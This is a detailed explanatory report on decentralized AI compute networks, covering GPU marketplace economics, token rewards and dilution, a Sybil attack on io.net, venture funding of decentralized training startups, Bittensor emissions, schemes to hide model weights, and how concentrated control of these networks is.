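Many of Folding@home's donors left after seeing their electricity bills. GPU marketplaces pay hardware owners rather than relying on donations. A supplier connects a machine, customers rent it over the internet, and the network may add a reward in its own token. The crypto industry calls such projects decentralized physical infrastructure networks, or DePIN.

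Akash is a general cloud marketplace with its own blockchain, and io.net bundles GPUs into clusters for AI work. Aethir rents out GPUs for AI and graphics, and Render began by rendering 3D images for artists. These marketplaces compete mainly on price. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that Akash reported average savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud.

### From listing a machine to getting paid

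The details differ between networks, but a rental usually works like this:

1. The supplier installs software that reports what hardware the machine has. io.net and Aethir also require a stake, a deposit of the network's tokens that a cheating supplier can lose.
2. The network tests the machine and lists it.
3. A customer describes a job. On Akash, suppliers bid for it and the customer accepts a bid.
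4. The customer puts money into escrow, and the supplier earns it as the rental runs.
5. The network checks that the machine stays online. Aethir's checkers do this every 15 minutes and also judge whether finished work meets its standards.
6. The supplier collects the rent, often in tokens, plus any reward for having been available.

io.net tests idle machines every hour with a puzzle like Bitcoin's. Its guide *Proof of Work* explains that the test also measures memory, so that a small GPU can't pass for a larger one. The test can occupy the machine for up to 15 minutes of each hour. It shows that the GPU exists and is fast enough, but not that it will do a customer's calculation correctly.

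Suppliers also earn tokens while nobody is renting their machines. io.net scores each device mostly on its hardware, and the device's share of the reward pool equals its share of the total score, according to io.net's *Block Rewards*. A device with 8,150 points out of 115 million would get about 567 tokens from a pool of 8 million. Those tokens would be worth $105 at the June 2026 price of $0.186 listed in Invezz's *io.net (IO)*. Being rented adds only half a point to the score. Aethir pays half of its rewards for staying online and half for work done, according to its *Rewards for Cloud Host*.

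### What happens when the token halves

Suppose a supplier owns eight H100s. Customers rent them a quarter of the time at $1.40 per GPU-hour, and the network pays 15,000 tokens a month. Each GPU draws 1.25 kilowatts including its share of the server, and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Monthly income and costs | Token at $0.20 | Token at $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2,044 | $2,044 |
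| Token reward | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Electricity | −$1,241 | −$1,241 |
| Left over | $3,803 | $2,303 |

Halving the token price cuts what the supplier has left by 39%, even though customers pay the same amount. The supplier also has to recover the cost of the GPUs. Galaxy Research estimates that a top GPU costs more than $30,000, so eight cost at least $240,000, or $4,000 a month over five years. Even at the higher token price, the supplier falls slightly short of that. Without tokens, customers would have to rent the machines about 64% of the time to cover both electricity and the purchase. These networks therefore suit people who already own hardware much better than people who would have to buy it.

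Delayed payment adds to the risk. Aethir deducts a 5% fee, then typically releases 30% of the reward at once, 30% after 90 days and 40% after 180 days. If the token's price halved during the first 90 days and stayed there, a $3,000 reward would be worth about $1,850.

io.net's paper *The Incentive Dynamic Engine (IDE)* describes how such losses could cause a "negative spiral". Suppliers leave when the token falls, the network has less to offer customers, and the token falls further. A sudden price rise has the opposite effect, attracting suppliers who don't stay.

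In 2026 io.net changed its payments to protect suppliers from this. It now sets an hourly payout in dollars:

payout = active GPUs × (target return per GPU + running costs)

It then releases however many tokens that takes at the current price. If the token's price halves, the supplier in the example gets 30,000 tokens and still earns $3,000, but the reserve empties twice as fast. Crypto Breaking's *io.net’s New Tokenomics Links Burns to GPU Demand* (2026), which summarizes a report that io.net commissioned, puts the unissued pool at 231 million tokens, of which io.net aims to destroy at least 115 million. The rest would be worth about $22 million at the June price and $11 million if the price halved. Simulations for io.net found that supplier income survived a 50% price crash, but that protection ends when the reserve runs out.

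Akash, by contrast, already let customers pay suppliers in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. This kept suppliers' income stable but created little demand for Akash's own token, AKT, so in March 2026 Akash switched to a burn-and-mint system. Crypto AI Tracker reports that Render has used the same model since 2023. On Akash, a customer's $100 is used to buy AKT on the open market, which is then destroyed, and the supplier receives a credit worth $100. When the supplier cashes in the credit, the network creates $100 worth of new AKT at the current price. If AKT trades at $0.50 when the customer pays, 200 AKT are destroyed. If the price then falls to $0.25, the network has to create 400 AKT to pay the supplier. The supplier still receives $100 worth of AKT, but the 200 additional tokens dilute existing holders.

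*A Control Theoretic Approach to Infrastructure-Centric Blockchain Tokenomics* (2022) recommends adjusting how many tokens a network creates and destroys as prices and demand change. This can smooth suppliers' income, but the network still needs customers.

### Fake GPUs

Rewards for availability give people a reason to list GPUs that don't exist. A fake GPU would fail as soon as a customer rented it, but while it appears idle, the person who listed it can collect rewards at almost no cost.

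In April 2024, when io.net was promising rewards to suppliers ahead of its token launch, critics on X, most prominently the former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli, pointed out that its GPU counts did not agree. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, Ahmad Shadid, then chief executive, replied that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in a Sybil attack, in which a few people pose as many participants.

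Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that some attackers on io.net used virtual GPUs, while others used leaked user IDs to display nonexistent machines. The network had recently reported more than 500,000 nodes. A first round of tests left 120,000, and further checks left about 12,000 GPUs that Shadid, the CEO, called real and usable in clusters. Some honest suppliers also dropped out of the count because they had to restart and update their software. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after the security update.

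Shadid had good reason to blame attackers, and there clearly were some. But io.net had published the larger numbers before it could verify them, and a month earlier it had raised $30 million at a valuation of $1 billion. One of its executives called the company "collateral damage in a personal situation", which might explain Shkreli's interest but doesn't explain the missing GPUs.

Shadid resigned two days before the token launch that June, according to *io.net*, an unsigned review from Own Your Mind. io.net now requires hourly tests, a minimum time online and a stake. Yet the review, which describes conditions in March 2026, lists 327,000 registered GPUs, of which io.net verified about 6,720 as active each day. That is about 2%, roughly the share that passed the checks in 2024.

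The stake is also a weak deterrent because it starts at 200 tokens per chip, which was worth nearly $1,300 at the token's 2024 peak but $37 in June 2026. The new dollar payouts still depend on the number of active GPUs, so a fake GPU that passed the tests would earn money. Akash was also working on verification in 2026, and a funding request listed in Polkachu's *Core Engineering* (2026) included supplier checks recorded on the blockchain.

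### How much hardware customers pay for

Customer spending is a better measure of a network's size than the number of machines it lists. The last column of the table shows how many GPUs each network's revenue would rent around the clock at $1.40 an hour. Akash's rented GPUs earned at most that rate on average in early 2026, since its revenue also includes rentals without GPUs. An H100 usually costs more to rent, so the same revenue would rent fewer H100s than the table shows.

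| Network and period | Listed | In use | Customer revenue | Equivalent GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, first quarter of 2026 | 334 GPUs | 84 | $253,250 | 84 |
| io.net, spring 2026 | About 6,720 verified daily | No clear figure | $35,000–36,000 a day | About 1,060 |
| Aethir, third quarter of 2025 | 435,000 "containers" | About 154,000 | $39.8 million | About 12,900 |

The Akash figures come from the research firm Messari, as reported in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. Messari's 33.7% GPU utilization rate looks like an error. The 84 rented GPUs are 25% of the 334 total, and dividing them by the 250 idle GPUs instead gives roughly the higher figure.

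Akash's rental income fell from $851,700 in the third quarter of 2025 to $460,510 in the fourth and $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026, although BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported utilization above 80% heading into 2026 and described Akash's growth as compelling. The number of new rentals rose, so customers were probably running smaller jobs. Akash's token gained 41.6% in the first quarter of 2026, while revenue fell 45%.

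io.net depends heavily on one customer. A press release published as The Defiant's *io.net to Burn Up to 12M Tokens as Network Closes $8M Deal* (2026) says a single contract brings in about $650,000 a month, which would be around 60% of the network's revenue. Token rewards have also been substantial. io.net issued about 69 million tokens in its first two years, or 2.9 million a month, to suppliers and people who stake tokens. At the June 2026 price these would be worth about $530,000 a month, half as much as customers were paying. At the 2024 peak price, they would have been worth more than $18 million a month.

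Aethir's figures are the largest and hardest to interpret. Aethir (2025) claimed 340 million compute hours for the quarter, equivalent to 154,000 containers running continuously, with revenue of 12 cents per container-hour. That price is far too low for a whole datacenter GPU, so a container is probably a fraction of one or a much weaker chip. DailyCoin's *DePIN Hits $10B* cites Messari's estimate that all physical-infrastructure networks together earned $72 million in revenue recorded on blockchains in 2025. Aethir's claimed revenue for the second and third quarters alone is about that much, so most of it is presumably not recorded on a blockchain, where outsiders could check it.

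An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed, the rate Epoch AI assumes for big datacenters, does about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Even if every GPU were an H100, Akash's 334 would need more than three years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, io.net's 1,060 about a year, and Aethir's 12,900 about a month.

Aethir could supply a training run large enough to concern European regulators, but only if the run's developers outbid all of Aethir's existing customers. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take ten months, not counting any time lost to slow connections. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists single clusters of 42,000 GPUs at the cloud company CoreWeave and 200,000 at SpaceXAI.

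### Who supplies the machines and what customers run on them

The suppliers include gamers, former crypto miners and datacenters. io.net accepts some Apple laptops and GPUs with as little as 4 gigabytes of memory, which are of little use for training a large model. Better hardware usually comes from companies. Aethir's *Axe Compute’s AI Infrastructure Play* (2026) advertises clusters of H100s and B200s, and datacenter operators have long dominated Akash's supply. But Akash had only 58 active suppliers in early 2026, averaging fewer than six GPUs each.

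Akash is trying to attract home users with Homenode, a programme that lets them rent out gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 for answering AI queries (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). Akash presents this as protection against attacks on datacenters, since machines in Seoul would keep working if someone bombed a site in the Gulf.

io.net is moving in the other direction. Its paper argues that stable dollar payments will attract "professional, long-term infrastructure providers rather than opportunistic miners or hobbyists". Professional suppliers are more useful to a company training a model, but they also have registered businesses and addresses, which weakens the claim that such networks are out of governments' reach.

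Most of the AI work on these networks seems to be inference, or running a finished model to answer queries. Rendering and inference suit scattered machines because each image or query can go to a different computer. Akash's service processed 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter in early 2026, and io.net later reported 4 billion.

These volumes take little compute compared with training. Running a 72-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens a day for a year would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what training Covenant-72B took. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* identifies slow communication over the public internet as the main drawback of these networks, and it matters most in training. Akash's 2026 funding request also covered support for InfiniBand, the fast cabling that links servers within a datacenter. This support would make its marketplace more useful for training by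 letting customers rent a conventional cluster.

Low-communication methods let a project combine clusters from several suppliers. Covenant-72B had twenty simultaneous participants with at least eight B200s each. Together they had about as much computing power as Akash's entire stock would have had if it consisted of H100s. Organizers who recruit participants directly can already gather as much computing power as a well-known marketplace has.

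### The Bitcoin comparison

Supporters can answer that these networks are young, and that Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will supply if they are paid. By Long's figures, Bitcoin's miners drew about 70 times as much power as Meta's planned H100s would, but he compares every Bitcoin miner in the world with one company's purchases. Epoch AI's worldwide estimate is 15.7 million H100-equivalents, which would use about 11 gigawatts at an H100's power draw. Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts is only about 1.6 times that.

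Bitcoin miners together run at 943 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10^18 guesses at the mining puzzle). Epoch AI estimates that this capacity would cost nearly $30 billion, based on one mining company's estimate that adding an exahash per second costs $30 million. The same amount would pay for an AI datacenter of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The mining company assumes that each exahash costs $30 million, of which about $19 million buys mining chips and $11 million pays for buildings and power supply. On that basis, roughly $18 billion of Bitcoin's equipment consists of chips that compute only one mathematical function and cannot train a model. The same assumptions imply that mining uses about 14 gigawatts. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs $30 billion, about 14 times as much as a gigawatt of mining capacity, so filling all the miners' sites with AI hardware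 would cost around $420 billion. Long's comparison of electricity use does not account for this difference in cost.

Ethereum is a closer precedent because its miners used ordinary graphics cards until it abandoned mining in 2022. Its history shows that tokens can attract GPUs in large numbers, but those miners, like Bitcoin's, worked on separate puzzles and did not have to exchange updates.

Checking the work is also much harder than in mining, because the obvious way to verify a gradient is to compute it again. A network could recompute a random sample of batches. If it rechecked 5% of them and a machine faked one batch in ten, the machine would have about a 0.7% chance (0.995^1000) of escaping detection over 1,000 batches. Rechecking takes 5% more compute, and different GPUs round numbers differently, so two correct results may not match exactly. The network would also need a penalty larger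 than the profit from cheating, and a $37 stake is unlikely to be enough.

Bitcoin also pays far more than any GPU marketplace. VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) puts miners' revenue at $28.5 million a day, about 800 times what io.net's customers pay. All of io.net's unissued tokens were worth about $43 million in June, or a day and a half of mining revenue. Bitcoin pays miners mostly in new coins that investors want to hold, so it does not need anyone to rent its machines. A training network would need either paying customers or investors willing to buy its token on a similar scale.

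Miners own sites with large power connections, which are valuable for AI. VanEck reports that mining income per unit of computing power was near a multi-year low in July 2026, when older machines were barely breaking even or losing money. Some mining companies have responded by turning to AI. CleanSpark has a $6.6 billion AI deal, and TeraWulf has signed a lease with Anthropic.

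## How venture capital and tokens pay for decentralized training

Groups that train models have to pay for chips and electricity long before the models can earn anything. GPU marketplaces don't solve this problem, because they only connect hardware owners with customers who can already pay. Decentralized projects have raised most of their money from venture capital firms, many of them crypto specialists, and from tokens.

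Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that six startups had raised about $145 million. Nous Research had raised $50 million, Gensyn $43 million, Prime Intellect and Flower Labs $20 million each, Pluralis $7.6 million and Berkeley Compute $5 million. The estimate is slightly low because it omits about $20 million that Nous had raised before its $50 million round, according to The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round for decentralized AI project*. Even with that money, the six companies together could have rented the chips for only one training run of 10^26 FLOP, which Sastry and colleagues priced at $100 million or more.

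| Company and date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensyn, 2023 | $43 million | Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Not public |
| Prime Intellect, April 2024 | $5.5 million | CoinFund, Distributed Global | Not public |
| Prime Intellect, February 2025 | $15 million | Founders Fund | Not public |
| Pluralis, March 2025 | $7.6 million | CoinFund, Union Square Ventures | Not public |
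| Nous Research, April 2025 | $50 million | Paradigm | $1 billion, for its tokens |
| Prime Intellect, July 2026 | $130 million | Radical Ventures | $1 billion |
| Nous Research, autumn 2026 | $90 million | Robot Ventures | $1.5 billion |

Prime Intellect's and Nous's 2026 rounds raised a combined $220 million, more than all six startups had raised by mid-2025. The investment firm Iconiq and the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell joined Prime Intellect's round, according to Axios (2026). Nous's backers included Nvidia, Samsung and Union Square Ventures, according to Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* (2026).

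Prime Intellect and Nous were already selling products, with revenue running at more than $100 million a year for Prime Intellect and about $36 million for Nous. Pluralis had no product when it raised its $7.6 million, and its founder, Alexander Long, said investors were betting on the team.

### Shares, token sales and emissions

An investor who buys equity owns part of a company and profits if the company does. The company can spend the money on anything, including a training run, but it eventually needs customers or a buyer.

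In a token sale, a project sells digital assets that its network will use for payments, votes or rewards. Buyers usually own no part of the company, so they profit only if other people want the token. With emissions, a network creates new tokens on a schedule and gives them to the people who do its work. This raises no money in advance, and existing holders bear the cost because each new token reduces their share of the total.

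Companies often combine these methods. Pluralis sold shares together with a warrant that entitles investors to tokens if the company ever issues them, according to Weiss (2025) in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*. The warrant protects investors if most of the project's value ends up in a token rather than in the company.

Paradigm, a crypto venture firm, invested $50 million in Nous at a valuation of $1 billion, based on a token that did not yet exist. If that valuation covered every token Nous might issue, the investment would have bought about 5% of them. Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, reported that Nous had not yet decided whether to reward contributors with its own token or with Solana's.

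Nous's co-founder Karan Malhotra told Schwartz that payment would make people see lending their idle computers "less as a donation but more as a transaction". He admitted that AI researchers distrust crypto because it leaves "a lot of room for grift".

### What Bittensor pays out each day

Bittensor is the main example of paying for training through emissions. It adds a block to its blockchain about every 12 seconds, or 7,200 blocks a day. Each block used to create one TAO. On 14 December 2025 the network halved this to half a TAO, according to The Weal's *Bittensor (TAO) Price Prediction* (2026), so it now creates 3,600 TAO a day. The dollar value of the subsidy therefore depends on the price:

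daily subsidy = 3,600 × price of TAO

| Date | Price of TAO | New TAO a day | Subsidy a day | Over a year at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (record price) | $768 | 7,200 | $5.5 million | $2.0 billion |
| 7 March 2026 | $175 | 3,600 | $630,000 | $230 million |
| 13 March 2026 | $235 | 3,600 | $846,000 | $309 million |
| Late July 2026 | $190 | 3,600 | $684,000 | $250 million |
| 7 September 2026 | $265 | 3,600 | $953,000 | $348 million |

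The September price comes from Bevah (2026), *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today*, and the July price from a paid advertisement, *Bittensor Prognose 2026, TAO fällt auf 190 Dollar vor der Grayscale-Frist* (2026). Neither is a reliable guide to the December price. The Rio Times' *Bitcoin Falls Below Key Floor. Is Online Banking Safe?* (2026) reports that Bitcoin ended 4 December at about $45,500 after heavy selling, two days after US security agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If TAO fell to $100, the subsidy would fall to $360,000 a day.

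At any of the prices in the table, one year of emissions is worth more than the six startups had raised by mid-2025. TAO holders pay for these emissions through dilution. The network creates about 1.3 million TAO a year, and 9.6 million were in circulation in March 2026, so the share of a holder who earned no rewards would shrink by about 12% in a year. Recipients of new TAO must also sell some of it to pay for electricity and chips, so the price can hold only if other people keep buying.

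Templar, the Bittensor subnet that trained Covenant-72B, drew on the network's token subsidy. Each subnet has its own token, which people buy with TAO, Bittensor's main token. Since November 2025, Bittensor has divided new TAO among subnets according to how much TAO people move into and out of them. Under the network's standard rules, miners receive 41% of a subnet's rewards, validators and their backers 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%.

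Covenant-72B used about 160 B200 chips at a time, which would cost $15,360 a day at an assumed rent of $4 an hour each. Miners receive 41% of a subnet's rewards, so the subnet would need about $37,500 a day in rewards for their share to cover the rent. That was 4.4% of Bittensor's subsidy at the price on 13 March 2026, assuming the subnet's tokens are worth as much as the TAO the network allots to it. Renting 10,000 of these chips would cost $960,000 a day, slightly more than the whole network's subsidy at September's price. Jack Clark counts tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in a modern frontier run, so emissions would have to be worth many times more to pay for one.

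Emissions have one advantage over the other methods. Covenant AI could publish its model under a free licence because the miners' pay did not depend on anyone buying access to it. But a subnet that persuades people to buy its token gets a larger share of new TAO, so its team profits from announcing results in the most exciting terms.

### Funds that sell exposure to TAO

Some investors want to bet on Bittensor without handling crypto themselves. Grayscale sells shares in a trust that holds TAO, and investors can trade them through an ordinary brokerage account. Yuma builds subnets and runs funds that hold baskets of subnet tokens. Digital Currency Group, a crypto holding company, owns Grayscale and founded Yuma.

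Such a fund buys TAO from existing holders, so its money helps training only indirectly, by supporting the token's price. If TAO rises by $10, the network's contributors together receive an extra $36,000 a day, or about $13 million over a year, while the holders of the 9.6 million tokens in circulation immediately gain $96 million.

Token holders therefore have a strong financial interest in people believing that centralized AI is dangerous. TAO had a market value of about $2 billion in March, so a 30% rise from that level, like the brief one after the Fable 5 order, would be worth about $600 million. Grayscale, which used the order to argue for decentralized alternatives, earns fees on a fund whose value rises when people accept that argument.

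### Why Pluralis wants to keep the weights hidden

Long argues that whoever pays to train a large model must eventually collect more from users than the training cost, which is impossible if the model is given away. He therefore wants the people who contribute compute to own the model and charge for its use.

The plan fails if a participant can copy the finished model. Splitting the model into stages keeps any participant from holding all of it, but someone could leave and rejoin under new names, collecting one stage at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a defence that repeatedly changes the stages so that those collected at different times don't work together.

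In a simplified example with single numbers, one stage ends by multiplying by 3 and the next begins by multiplying by 4, so together they multiply by 12.

1. The network picks a random number, say 2. The earlier stage multiplies its number by 2 and gets 6, while the later stage divides its number by 2 and gets 2. Together they still multiply by 12.
2. Both stages delete the random number.
3. Half a minute later the network picks another number, say 5. The stages now hold 30 and 0.4, which still multiply to 12.
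4. An attacker who copied the earlier stage when it held 6 and the later stage when it held 0.4 has a model that multiplies by 2.4, which is wrong.

Real stages hold large tables of numbers, or matrices. If V is the last matrix of one stage, U is the first matrix of the next and T is a random matrix that has an inverse, then:

(V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U

The defence adds little overhead. In the paper's tests, with a change every 30 seconds, it increased delay by about 3% and GPU memory use by 10% when running a model, and it increased training time by 1.6%.

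The paper also tested whether an attacker could repair mismatched pieces through further training. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the repair took at least 60% of the compute needed to train the model from scratch. That is a substantial deterrent, though the attacker could still save up to 40% of the compute. The researchers simulated everything on a single machine, so nobody yet knows how well the defence works on a real network.

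An attacker who holds every stage at once doesn't have to repair anything. If a model has seven stages and the network assigns machines to them at random, an attacker with seven machines has about a 0.6% chance of covering all seven, and one with 30 machines has about a 93% chance. The paper assumes that any attacker controls only a tiny part of the network, which is more plausible for a large network and a model with many stages than for today's runs of about 60 machines.

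Hiding a model's weights also doesn't stop a rival from paying for access, collecting a large number of responses and training its own model on them. The paper discusses such attacks as a separate problem.

### Whether the owners would get their money back

Suppose a network spends $10 million on compute and one contributor supplies $100,000 of it, for a 1% share. If users pay $6 million a year and running the model costs $4 million, the owners divide $2 million, and this contributor gets $20,000 a year. The contributor needs five years to recover the investment, and by then the model will be long out of date.

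A free model of the same quality would make this much worse. Anyone could download it and sell access for a little more than the $4 million it costs to run, so the network could charge no more than that, and its owners would have almost nothing to divide. Pluralis's business therefore depends on free releases ending, as Long predicts, or on its networks training better models than companies give away. Neither condition holds while Chinese companies keep publishing strong models.

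Another obstacle is that a decentralized network, unlike the large technology companies, has no products that people already use to build its model into. In a post for Pluralis, Long himself expects those companies to win for this reason once models are about equally good. He compares the situation to that of Standard Oil, which became a monopoly by controlling distribution while kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 cents.

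### How this fits with open source

Pluralis would let anyone see a model's code and training data and help train it, but would keep the weights hidden. Companies such as Meta usually publish the weights and keep the rest closed. Union Square Ventures calls Pluralis's approach "actually open" AI and says that the model would be "protocol-owned", with income from its use going to all contributors. Long describes hiding the weights as a "single compromise" that keeps every benefit of open source.

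A user could not run the model on a private machine or keep it if the network failed. The machines that hold it stay online because their owners earn money. If that income stopped and the owners left, the model would disappear, whereas published weights remain available after the company that made them closes.

In *Our Investment in Pluralis*, CoinFund partners Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma say they hope to develop AI "as a public good". Economists use that term for something nobody can be kept from using, such as street lighting. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, by contrast, says that a network can pay its contributors only if the model is "excludable", meaning that people can use it only through the network.

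Long also argues that his approach makes models easier to audit than publishing weights does. Outsiders could check the training recipe, which would improve on most published models. But the paper he co-wrote concedes that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. To address this, it suggests that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together.

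### Whether funding has changed the mission

Prime Intellect has changed the most. In 2024 it planned a protocol for "collective ownership of AI models" (Rowe, 2024, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*). Co-founder Vincent Weisser wanted to serve academics who lacked compute and people who wanted to build open models for ideological reasons. Crypto funds supplied most of the money.

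By July 2026, Prime Intellect was inviting businesses to "train frontier models you own". These models belong to the customer, whereas under the earlier plan they would have belonged to everyone who contributed. Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards, used the platform to train a 35-billion-parameter model that beat Claude Opus at finding answers in spreadsheets. Prime Intellect makes money by renting out GPUs, training models for customers and running those models.

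Customers seem a likelier cause of this change than the new investors, since businesses paid to adapt existing models and there is little sign that anyone would pay for a share in a new one. The investors probably did not cause it, because Prime Intellect had already trained INTELLECT-3 in a single datacenter in 2025 and reached $100 million in yearly revenue before the July round closed. Part of the 2024 plan survives. Weisser wanted people to shop for GPUs as they would for a flight or a hotel, and SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) reports that customers can now buy capacity from more than 50 datacenters through a kind of auction.

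The other companies have also found income outside decentralized pretraining. Nous raised its 2026 round to sell Hermes, its AI agent, to businesses. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* presents Gensyn's network as infrastructure for information markets, where people bet on the answers to questions and an AI model decides who was right. The network uses trading fees to buy back its token, then destroys 70% of what it buys, returns 29% to a treasury and pays 1% to whoever triggers the purchase. The treasury holds 40.4% of all the tokens and helps pay for development, so Gensyn's budget also depends partly on the token's price.

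Chipmakers have their own reasons to invest. Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* lists Nvidia as both an investor in Prime Intellect and a customer. Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to a few very large companies, some of which design their own, so it benefits if thousands of smaller firms start training models. The decentralists also want more model builders, but Nvidia's interest conflicts with their wish to escape central points of control, because those builders would all depend on Nvidia.

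One of Nous's backers is 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. This is politically awkward because Nous promises AI beyond the reach of those in power, and his father's administration ordered the Fable 5 suspension that many decentralists cite as proof of their case. There is no evidence that the fund has influenced Nous.

Some investors also cite safety as a reason to fund more AI developers. Union Square Ventures quotes its partner Albert Wenger, who says that the safest number of superintelligent AI systems is zero and the least safe is one, so "our odds get better the more there are". If he is right, funding a second or third system makes sense once a first is inevitable. Building none would still be safer, but investors could not profit from that.

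### Political spending on AI rules

Andreessen Horowitz, which led Gensyn's 2023 round and gave Nous a grant, was also a major donor to Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and Fairshake spent more than $100 million on the 2024 US elections.

In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a similar committee for AI, with more than $100 million in initial commitments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another founding donor. The committee wants a single national set of rules in place of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on the safety of the largest AI models.

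This campaign does little for decentralized training. California's SB 53 applies only to training runs far larger than any decentralized one so far, so defeating laws like it would mainly help OpenAI, Google and Meta. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, so its political interests extend well beyond the decentralized networks it has funded. Decentralists who oppose both regulation and the power of the big labs have allies here who share only their opposition to regulation.

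In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and candidates who favour them. Decentralists can fairly object that Anthropic could afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals could not. No decentralized project has as much to spend on elections, so the arguments that reach voters come mostly from companies and investors with large stakes in centralized AI.

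## How decentralized the networks are in practice

Decentralized AI projects attract contributors and investors with the promise that nobody will control the result. A network can keep part of that promise and break the rest. Its hardware may sit in hundreds of homes while one company decides who joins, or it may admit anyone while a few people hold the keys to its software. It helps to look separately at six layers where someone could have control:

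1. Supplying the hardware
2. Coordinating the run, including who may join
3. Checking the work and choosing which contributions count
4. Holding the tokens, if there are any
5. Upgrading the code
6. Holding the model's weights

Control over the code matters more than control over the other layers, because people who can upgrade the code can usually rewrite the rules for those layers too. They can't take back weights that someone has already published, though.

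### Two measures of concentration

The Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's inventor, is the smallest number of parties who together control a majority of something. A higher number means control is more spread out.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 if one party holds almost everything. With n holdings in order from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ, and a total of S:

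Gini = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) ÷ (n × S) − (n + 1) ÷ n

Suppose five people hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 tokens, 100 in total. The two largest holders have 65, more than half, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2. The Gini coefficient is 2 × (8 + 24 + 45 + 100 + 200) ÷ 500 − 6 ÷ 5, or about 0.31.

Both results depend on who is counted. If 95 people with no tokens open accounts, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.97, although the same two people still hold a majority. If the largest holder splits their 40 tokens evenly among four accounts, a majority takes three accounts but still only two people. Anyone can open many accounts on a blockchain, so counting accounts can make a network look less concentrated than it is.

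### Control of the training runs

The table shows who could control four of the layers in the main runs. The hardware figures assume that each participant or node had a different owner and supplied the same amount of compute, so the true numbers are probably lower.

| Layer | Covenant-72B (on Bittensor) | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Consilience (Nous) | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the hardware | About 9 of 17 participants | 8 of 14 nodes | Participants Nous approved | About 31 of 60 nodes |
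| Admission | Open to anyone with the hardware | Prime Intellect | Nous | Pluralis |
| Coordination | One validator | Prime Intellect | A smart contract on Solana | Pluralis |
| Complete weights | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Pluralis |

Joining Covenant-72B required no approval, but it had the most expensive entry requirement, eight B200 chips, which would cost $768 a day to rent at $4 an hour each. The network paid participants in tokens, but they first needed the machines or the money to rent them. INTELLECT-1's nodes had eight H100s each, which is also datacenter equipment. Pluralis required much less. *Node0*, the guide to its 2025 run, set the minimum at a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the 2026 run required 24 gigabytes.

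Smaller models make it easier to take part on Bittensor too. Bittensor Commons' *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) reports that a team called Chutes announced an 8-billion-parameter run on RTX 5090 gaming cards at a cost of $6,500.

Covenant-72B's hardware was fairly well spread. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates at any time, and the run used 16.9 of them per round. The software scaled each update against the median so that nobody could dominate by sending an unusually large one. But a single validator scored the updates and chose which to include, and participants had to upload their work to storage from one company, Cloudflare. Cloudflare had less control than the validator because the organizers could have found another storage company.

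The organizers also steered the run. When fewer people took part than expected, the organizers held the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) steady for 13,500 steps to make the training last longer. Late in the run, when progress stalled, they reduced the size of the combined updates. Training runs need such decisions, and none of the projects has shown how a large group of strangers could make them well.

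Prime Intellect and Nous Research took some of the coordination off their own servers. According to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, Prime Intellect's machines find one another through a directory that they maintain together, using software from the Hivemind project. Nous put Psyche's coordinator in a smart contract on Solana, which holds the authoritative record of a run's state. A run can therefore continue if a company server fails. However, developers who publish a program on Solana can keep the right to replace it, so the contract limits Nous's control only if Nous has given up that right. Nous also chose who took part, though its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* promised a gradual move to open entry after an initial period of central screening.

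Gensyn's tokens are more concentrated than its users' hardware. If the treasury could vote with its 40.4% of the tokens, it would need only another 9.7% for a majority.

Pluralis describes its models as collectively owned, but only Pluralis held every piece of Pluralis-8B and could have assembled the complete weights. The other three projects published their weights. A company that controls a training run but releases the model has less lasting power over its users than a network that spreads the training among many people but withholds the model.

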